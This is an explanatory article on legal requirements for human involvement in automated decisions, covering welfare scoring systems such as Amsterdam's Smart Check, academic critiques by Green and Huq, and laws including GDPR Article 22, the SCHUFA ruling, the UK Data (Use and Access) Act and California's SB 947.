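# Human-in-the-loop requirements as a remedy for opacity, bias, legal insecurity and systemic risk in automated decisions

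## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal duty to have a person make, approve or be able to change individual decisions that involve an automated decision system. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends, scores or ranks an outcome for a person, using fixed rules or machine learning. The outcome may be a welfare benefit, a job interview, a loan, an insurance premium or a night in custody. These requirements now appear in data protection law, AI law and rules for public agencies. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions.

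Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) recall in *Humans in the loop* that the expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, kept human intervention to a minimum because it seemed inefficient or inconsistent. That view changed because of a series of well-publicised failures, including the finding of racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts. Lawmakers now look to human intervention to remedy opacity, bias, legal insecurity and systemic risk in automated decisions.

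### From data to decision

Most automated decision systems take in data about a person, calculate a result such as a score, a category or a place in a ranking, and apply a rule that turns the result into an outcome. *What is ADM?*, March 2026 draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a car insurer. The insurer's software analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", and converts the class into a risk score. The insurer then bases the driver's premium on that score.

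The city of Amsterdam built a system of this kind, called Smart Check, for welfare applications and tested it in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the applicant's housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits among the inputs. The model was trained on past investigations to find patterns associated with applications that needed a closer look. It combined 15 data points into one risk score, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the code for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. One employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and gave advice, and a third, in another department, granted or refused the benefit. Applications below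 the threshold went to ordinary staff, who could still refer them for investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's older system turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1, and that officials ranked every benefit recipient in the city by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation.

Amsterdam's register entry states that Smart Check involved "no automated decision-making". That is right in the sense that an employee made the final decision on every benefit. The ICO likewise reserves the term for solely automated decisions, in which no human had a real influence on the outcome. But the software sorted applicants into those who would face an investigator and those who probably would not, and an investigator could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog over the EU's own institutions,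 uses the term more broadly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a recommendation often rests on a series of smaller decisions that the software has already made.

Whether a human decides depends partly on which step counts as the decision. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with a lift. Lift operators have disappeared, so no human is in the loop if the task is to move the car to the requested floor. But if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger has always been in the loop.

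### Where the person can stand

Suppose a welfare agency handles 10,000 claims a month, and its software proposes whether to grant or refuse each one. The software is wrong in 5% of cases, or 500 claims a month. Some of these errors would deny money to people entitled to it, and others would pay people who are not. The screen does not show which proposals are wrong. An official looks at each proposal and either signs it or overrides it by entering the opposite result. The agency sends no letter without an official's signature.

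This official is *in the loop* because no decision is made unless the official acts. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that decides by itself, and can intervene. Under a right to *review on request*, the decision takes effect first, and a person reviews it only if the claimant asks. If nobody has any of these roles, humans are *out of the loop*, or "off" it. The same agency could adopt any of the four arrangements without changing its scoring software.

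| Where the official stands | What happens to a claim | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The official signs or overrides the proposal, and then the letter goes out | There is no decision, and the claimant waits |
| On the loop | The letter goes out in the evening unless the official stops it | The proposal becomes the decision |
| Review on request | The letter goes out at once, and an official reopens the claim if the claimant objects | The decision stands |
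| Out of the loop | The letter goes out at once, and no official looks at the claim | The decision stands |

People outside this debate use "human in the loop" differently, which causes confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term to three separate origins. In aviation it meant an operator who prevents harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant someone who authorises a consequential act. In machine learning it meant people whose feedback or labels help to train a model, and who may never see anybody's claim.

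Lawyers also disagree among themselves. Crootof and colleagues count everyone involved in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would place "on" it and people who have no real chance of doing the job well. They chose this wide definition deliberately, to match how lawmakers tend to write. Some authors add a person *over the loop*, whom *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This person oversees the system as a whole, and an agency could have plenty of that kind of control without any human looking at a single claim.

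### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think talk of loops obscures more than it reveals. They instead ask a causal question, whether there would be a decision without the human. If not, the human's role is *constitutive*, like a gate that must open before any decision comes out. If the system produces decisions by default and the human can only prevent, modify or override them, the role is *corrective*, like a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run.

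The break is easy to miss because engineers often rank systems on a scale of increasing automation. At level 5 of one influential scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so the human's silence blocks the decision. At level 6, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so silence lets the decision through. Baum and Laux see this as a change of kind rather than one more step in automation.

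On this account, a compulsory signature always makes a gate, however routine the signing has become. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead sort cases by how much the human can contribute to the answer. In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one proposed route does "trivial monitoring", a driver who picks from several routes performs an "endpoint action", and a driver who settles times, stops and priorities with the machine along the way is in "involved interaction". They treat trivial monitoring as a form of being *on* the loop. An official who had to sign every claim, but whose only alternative was to halt it, would therefore be *in* the loop for Baum and Laux and *on* the loop for Chiodo and colleagues. An advantage of the causal test is that one can usually settle it by asking what happens when the official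 is absent.

Corrective roles also differ in timing. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can intervene before a given decision takes effect, a person who reviews logs afterwards and adjusts the system for the future, and a person who sets limits in advance on what the system may do. Of the three, only the first can change that particular decision. Holding a day's letters for review before they go out still counts as this kind of control, because the correction can arrive in time. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into any of the three roles. It is corrective, because the decision exists without it, but it reopens one past decision, while the person who reviews logs improves later ones.

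A gate protects people from decisions that no human made. Part of its value does not depend on how many mistakes the official catches, because the claimant has someone who is answerable, can be asked for reasons, and has dealt with the claimant as a person. Crootof and colleagues list such purposes alongside error correction, and stress that lawmakers may want a human in the loop for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A switch protects people from a system that goes wrong, so its value depends entirely on the overseer's ability to notice trouble and act on it. It offers little to a claimant who objects to a machine deciding at all, since most claims pass through with no human contribution.

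The gate and the switch also fail differently. If the agency's official is ill for a month, a gate makes all 10,000 claimants wait, even the 9,500 whose proposals were right, while a switch lets every letter go out, including the 500 that were wrong.

Baum and Laux use the distinction to explain how two European provisions that people often lump together differ. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and, read literally, requires a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which calls for a switch and someone prepared to use it. Baum and Laux argue that a good switch may protect people better than a gate where someone merely clicks "approve".

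How much thought a person gives a decision before approving it can vary from case to case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected on a low automated score with a click from a manager. Although a manager took part in both decisions, only the first had what lawyers call meaningful human involvement, which means involvement by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result.

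The same person often has to approve individual decisions and catch faults that call for stopping the system. An official at a welfare agency signs each claim, and the agency may also count on that official to notice if the software starts refusing, say, everyone with two part-time jobs. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles because someone whose signature keeps the process running is part of it and may lack the distance to judge it, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily. They suggest putting an independent overseer above the front line to look at patterns across many decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) makes a related distinction between controls for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people and additional controls for systems whose operators have the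 authority to suspend them or disregard their decisions.

### The four problems

Opacity means that people cannot find out how a result came about. A claimant may not know that software scored the claim, and the agency may struggle to explain the score even when it wants to. The ICO lists both among the risks of automated decisions. Some systems are less opaque than others. Amsterdam, for example, deliberately chose a type of model that let staff see which data had led to a label.

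Bias means systematically worse results for some groups than for others, often because the software has learned from records of unequal treatment. It can be hard to identify even with full data, because which group is treated worse can depend on the measure used. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, Amsterdam's original model flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of the Dutch, according to figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the others.

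Legal insecurity is the lack of legal security, a phrase that translates terms such as the German *Rechtssicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad jurídica*. Lawyers writing in English usually say "legal certainty". People have legal certainty when they can foresee the rules, know who decided and why, and rely on a valid decision or challenge it. The EU's Court of Justice ties it to a clear and precise legal position that lets individuals know their rights in full and invoke them in court (quoted in Nordic Procurement Enforcement, *Legal certainty*). In December 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted a new version of its rule-of-law checklist (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission adopts its Updated Rule of Law Checklist*, 2025). According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the checklist's section on legal certainty requires public authorities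 to disclose that they are introducing AI systems and to ensure that the systems are reliable and interpretable.

Systemic risk is the risk of harm from many decisions that fail together because they share a system, its data or its speed. One program may make the same mistake five hundred times, such as using an out-of-date income figure every month until somebody finds it, while five hundred mistakes by fifty caseworkers would probably be of many kinds. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a separate sense, for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A benefits program can carry systemic risk in the ordinary sense without involving such a model.

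## Why lawmakers turn to a human decision-maker

Laws that stop computers from making decisions about people on their own have existed for nearly fifty years. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that appraised human conduct on automatic processing that described someone's profile or personality, and a second clause covered administrative decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) traces the European version of the idea to this act, though he found no sign that anyone had applied it to machine learning.

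In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive turned the ban into a personal right. Article 15 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate them. Countries implemented this differently. Italy, for example, banned such decisions in court proceedings but only let people object when a private company made one. The right had little effect anywhere. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave called it a "house of cards", and Huq knows of only one court decision that touched on it, in which a German court held that the right didn't cover credit scoring.

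People still disagree about what Article 15 was for. Bygrave thought it responded to the danger that automation would reduce people's role in shaping important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology, because it describes what automation does without explaining why that is bad. But Bygrave also gave a reason, in a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote. He feared that organisations would come to treat a person's "data shadow", the often misleading image of them in the organisations' records, as more authoritative than the person, and he saw this as a threat to human dignity.

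By 2021 the official reasons for human oversight had shifted towards safety, and it was now expected to prevent accidents as well as protect people's standing. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to fundamental rights and safety.

Requirements for a human decision-maker spread quickly after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found laws or bills in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa that prohibit solely automated decisions by default, much as the GDPR does. Laws or bills in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec, Uganda and the United States permit such decisions but protect the people they affect. Canada required its federal agencies to have a human make the final decision when the likely impact is high.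 Politicians now apply the principle to AI in general. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

### What 41 policies ask for

To find out what these policies expect the human to do, Green collected 41 documents, keeping every one he found that gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public sector algorithms. They comprise 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. One kind helps criminal courts decide whom to detain and how to sentence. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child welfare workers in one county choose which families to investigate. Green searched for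 recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic papers and news stories, and looked for documents from the tools' vendors and managers.

He then coded them inductively, drawing his categories from the documents instead of fixing them beforehand. In each document, he looked for the central principle of human oversight and any practical means of achieving it. He found three approaches.

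Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means. Twelve of these explicitly let people request human review afterwards. Another 14 documents stress human *discretion*. Allegheny County, for instance, assured the public that its tool did not dictate any screening decision, because supervisors had full discretion. The remaining seven call for *meaningful* human input, to rule out rubber-stamping. They suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

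The proportions are weak evidence about the world's laws as a whole. Green deliberately sought out documents on two American tools, and these make up ten of the 14 in the discretion group. His survey also stops at about 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. A firmer finding is that the documents within each group repeat the same words and phrases, consistently enough to have made the coding easier.

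### The case for a human

Green ultimately rejects human-in-the-loop requirements, but he explains their appeal well. He begins with agencies that deal directly with the public, such as courts, police forces, schools and welfare offices. Their staff need fixed rules to treat everyone equally, but they also need discretion to respond to each person's circumstances. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called this an "essential paradox", because more of one means less of the other and no formula gives the right balance.

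Discretion lets an official deal sensibly with a case that nobody foresaw, but it also exposes people to the prejudices and moods of someone they did not elect. People who want less discretion favour software because it applies the same test to every claim. Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. People who want more discretion object to software because it can't make an exception that its designers did not provide for. A human-in-the-loop requirement seems to satisfy both groups, because the software applies rules consistently while a person can still make exceptions.

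Crootof and colleagues, for example, imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for almost everyone, but a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often no longer checked and, when they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a human had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud. The audit doesn't prove that human review reduced errors, since the cases that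 reached a human may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is still a poor result. But it is understandable that people who had been through the automated process asked for human review.

The argument from dignity applies regardless of how often the machine errs. In its strong form, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to the person's account or making it possible to contest the result. An official who never reads the file and so changes nothing would satisfy the strong form but not the weaker one.

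There is some evidence that people care whether a human makes the decision. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But they cared far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party that had aggregated it.

Supporters also want someone to be answerable. They fear that officials will hand hard decisions to software to escape blame. A named person with the power, information, judgment and time to decide can fairly take responsibility for the outcome.

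Finally, lawmakers can require a human decision without anyone having to inspect the system, which may be secret or too complex to follow. Regulating how a system weighs its inputs would require that inspection, but a rule that an official must decide applies equally to a simple points table and a neural network. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defendant objected that he had little ability to examine COMPAS, the tool that had scored him. The court allowed judges to continue using the scores, provided they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool.

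Green thinks *Loomis* also exposes a contradiction in the remedy. The court hoped risk scores would improve sentencing, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and if it does, the judge's discretion has not kept the program's influence out.

### Nine roles for one person

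The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to different roles. Crootof and colleagues list nine, and one person may hold several at once. The table applies them to the official at the welfare agency.

| Role | What the official is there to do | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Change results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the claimant's situation | The facts of the claim and the power to change the result |
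| Resilience | Take over, or stop the software, when it breaks down | A way to stop it and the skill to work without it |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | Insight into how the result came about |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Time and attention |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control over it, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Presence |
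| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | The job |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | Access to the system and the ability to explain it |

The choice matters because each role has different requirements, as the right-hand column shows. An official who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain decisions must understand the system but does not need the power to change anything. One who is there to take the blame need only be present, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person.

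The roles can also conflict. A hospital might keep doctors in a process to protect their jobs even if their involvement leads to more injuries. Few people publicly defend a requirement on those grounds, so Crootof and colleagues suspect that professions often present job protection as error correction. This hides other solutions, such as a regulator requiring more accurate software, which would address errors but might eliminate jobs.

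Crootof and colleagues say that policymakers rarely state which role they want the human to play, and support this with examples but no count. They infer a mixture of corrective and dignitary aims from the draft AI Act, which required oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They suggest that worries about unequal treatment may explain why Colorado and the EU put humans in charge of checking facial recognition. Even specialists therefore have to guess at the purpose of these rules. Green's survey points the same way, since his three approaches describe how much human involvement a policy demands but not what it is for. Without a stated purpose, an agency can't train or equip its official properly, and nobody can tell whether the official has succeeded.

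### The MABA-MABA trap

When lawmakers do have a purpose in mind, they often want the machine to handle routine work and a person to handle the exceptions. Engineers call this division of work MABA-MABA, short for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". It goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of each, such as repetitive tasks for machines and improvising for humans.

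The lists contain some truth, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge, but combining a person and a machine does not guarantee the strengths of both, because it changes the work that each does. An official who used to assess claims now watches software assess them, and people are bad at staying alert while they watch. The official also gets less practice at assessing claims, and so may be less able to take over when the software fails. The combination can be worse than either alone if the human slows the machine down and adds prejudice to its consistent results.

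Crootof and colleagues illustrate the point with the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

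Sound judgment alone could not have saved that crew, because the system's design hid information they needed. A law that only requires a human to be involved runs the same risk. Supporters of human involvement can accept this. The law professor Frank Pasquale, for example, argues that software designed to assist professionals produces better results than either people or machines alone. His argument supports careful design, which a requirement to involve a human does not provide by itself.

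### Cheap to write, easy to copy

Politics helps to explain why the requirement has spread so far despite these problems. It is easy to write, since a legislature can forbid decisions "based solely on automated processing" in one sentence, without setting an error rate, choosing a measure of fairness or paying for inspectors. Other countries can easily copy it, as the repeated phrases in Green's documents suggest. It also lets politicians show that they have acted. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are mainly stand-ins, there to show that something has been done.

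Vendors also have good reasons to accept a human decision-maker. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, acknowledged that its program could make mistakes and advised staff to override the score where appropriate. Such advice costs a company far less than a legal standard of accuracy would. Having a human decide can also spare a developer other regulation. In the United States, medical software generally does not need approval as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's developers worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, their system for warning of sepsis, qualified for this exemption.

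According to Green, human oversight lets agencies and vendors promote an algorithm's strengths but play down its role when people object. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When the public objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for its staff.

Something similar happened in Detroit after police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

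None of this proves that lawmakers act in bad faith. A rule can be politically convenient and still be right.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning to assign benefits or burdens. People choose a system's goal, select its data and adjust it, so almost every automated decision already has some human involvement. A right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the system has classified a particular person. Huq finds no general justification for such a right.

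Huq starts with accuracy. Courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably low across many cases, without promising that every decision will be correct. For tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer errors than people. Adding a human reviewer may therefore make decisions less accurate, since the reviewer can miss the machine's errors and add new ones. Huq's main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The comparison is imperfect because judges might have been responding to circumstances that the guidelines ignored, though Huq doubts that they were.

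A harder case for him comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and discovered the mistake, which suggests that people like Taylor should be able to reach a human.

Huq replies that a right of review would also attract people who were correctly refused. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and reviewers can't easily tell an honest story from a false one. A mistaken reversal can also take a benefit away from someone in need. He would rather fix the records and the model, which would help everyone with the same problem, including those who never complain.

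Huq questions whether human decision-makers always respect dignity more than automated systems do. A welfare applicant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may be hurried or prejudiced. An impersonal system might be less humiliating. He adds that our wish for a human decision-maker may fade, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) likewise suggests that public preferences could shift towards decisions made by AI.

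Huq accepts that machines should not decide where the data are inadequate, where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision requires moral judgment. In other cases he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that avoids flawed training data, performs to industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

One reply is that the exception for moral questions may cover many of the decisions the rule was meant to govern. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement overlooks special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Huq would agree that a machine shouldn't decide a moral question, so the disagreement is over how many everyday decisions contain one. Deciding whether a claimant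 had a good excuse for missing an appointment, for example, takes more than the arithmetic needed to check whether their income is below a limit.

The accuracy argument also depends on the kind of error. Much of Huq's evidence concerns predictions of future crime, which human overrides have often made worse. Taylor's problem was a false record about her past, and a person with the right documents can often settle whether such a record is true, even if people are bad at forecasting. Huq's comparison also favours the machine most when it is well designed. He describes many of the systems that governments use as highly flawed, and a claimant who faces one of them today gains little from the prospect of a better one.

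The right to a human decision-maker may win recognition whatever philosophers conclude about it. Shany (2023) studies how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and finds that moral claims matter, but so do an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The spread of human-in-the-loop laws suggests that this right has considerable political support.

Huq acknowledges an objection that he can't fully answer. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan argues that the law's moral claim to people's allegiance depends on their taking part as responsible, equal citizens. If the state owes people a personal part in decisions about them, reducing errors will not make up for leaving them out. Huq says only that he does not find this view compelling as a general matter.

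## How the requirement is written into law and what counts as real human involvement

Legislatures word the requirement differently, so a welfare official who signs 10,000 decisions a month may satisfy one law and fall short of another. In the United States alone, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, some bills prohibit "solely relying" on AI, others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others require "oversight", "meaningful review" or "intervention".

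An official who works 160 hours a month has about 58 seconds for each of those claims. Such an official may understand the software's proposals and be free to override them without permission, but have no time to open a claimant's file. Whether the official's signature counts as enough human involvement depends on which of five main patterns the law follows. A law can ban decisions by software alone, permit them with safeguards, reserve the decision for a human, offer human review to people who ask for it, or require that someone be equipped to oversee the system.

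### Bans on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

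There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain safeguards. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

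In their guidelines on Article 22, Europe's data protection regulators anticipated the obvious way round the ban, which is to add a person who does nothing. The Dutch Data Protection Authority repeats their warning in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which says that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

A less obvious way is to split the decision between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the details as a trade secret and said that the decision had been the bank's. The bank couldn't explain the score it had relied on, so OQ couldn't get a full explanation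 from either organisation.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling departs from the German decision on credit scoring under the old Data Protection Directive. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

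After SCHUFA, a credit score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter. National courts have to decide how heavily the bank must rely on the score for this to happen, since the judgment gives no percentage. The ruling could also apply to public agencies. If a welfare office bought risk scores from a company and its officials nearly always followed them, the company might legally be the decision-maker.

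In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The proposed text lists when an organisation may rely solely on automated processing, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to it. The three exceptions stay, but a company could use the one for decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Regulators have read "necessary" more strictly, which makes the exception hard to use for a lender whose staff could assess the application themselves. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change.

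### Permission with safeguards

The UK has dropped the general ban. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

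An organisation may now make most such decisions by software alone, provided it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. For example, software alone could not decide a disability claim from medical records unless the claimant had explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or unless the law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest in using the data.

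These safeguards apply only when human involvement is not meaningful. If the agency insists that its official really decides each claim, it does not owe claimants the new right to human intervention. A claimant whose file nobody opened could therefore have fewer rights than one whose claim the agency openly left to the software, unless somebody shows that the official signed without meaningful review.

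The act lets ministers change the test by making regulations, which Parliament must approve, that declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. These regulations could clarify for organisations what "meaningful" requires, or they could allow arrangements that a court would have rejected.

The act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. This review compensates for the fact that the person affected may never learn about the decision. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The involvement of the 58-second official would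 be more than enough to put a decision outside that definition, and so would the presence of an official who could have intervened but never did.

### Laws that require a human to decide or corroborate

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the human's role depend on the system's impact. A federal department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper levels, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse. The directive exempts national security systems. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, which is a weakness because an answer that understates the impact can remove the need for a human. Requiring a human to make the final decision also does not settle how much thought they have to give it.

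California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to check the software's output. It applies from 1 July 2027. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as the country's first such law in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

The act, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the output. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written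 notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, with contact details for someone who can say more.

SB 947 goes further than giving a reviewer the power to override the software. A reviewer with that power must find a reason to depart from the software's output, whereas SB 947 requires someone to find support for it, so the employee benefits when there is doubt.

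But the act lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty door sensor records that a warehouse worker keeps leaving early, and the software recommends dismissal. If the reviewer checks the sensor's log, it will match the recommendation. A conversation with the worker's supervisor would be more likely to reveal the fault, but the act does not require one.

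An employer may also argue that the score was only one factor among several, since the act doesn't define "primarily". But once the other side has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The duty to corroborate does not cover hiring. Unions can also waive the act in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management, and some aviation, defence and space work is exempt.

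American states have been stricter about health insurance, where they often allow only doctors to refuse care. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

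These laws require a person to review refusals but let software approve claims on its own. If the welfare agency did the same, its official would have more time for the claims that the software proposed to refuse. This would help people who would otherwise be wrongly refused, but no official would see wrongful payments before they were made. The protection also depends on the stated reason for a refusal. An insurer that says a policy doesn't cover a treatment may not have made a judgment about medical necessity, so the review requirement may not apply.

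### Human review on request

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets organisations use software as they like, but it also lets people have an unfavourable decision reviewed. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, including benefits.

The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A human signature can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but not outside the act, because a score may influence the person who signs.

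The organisation must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of a decision that harms someone's access to a job, loan, benefit or similar opportunity, it must explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person may then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can also correct wrong facts about themselves, but the act doesn't require anyone to correct a prediction or a score.

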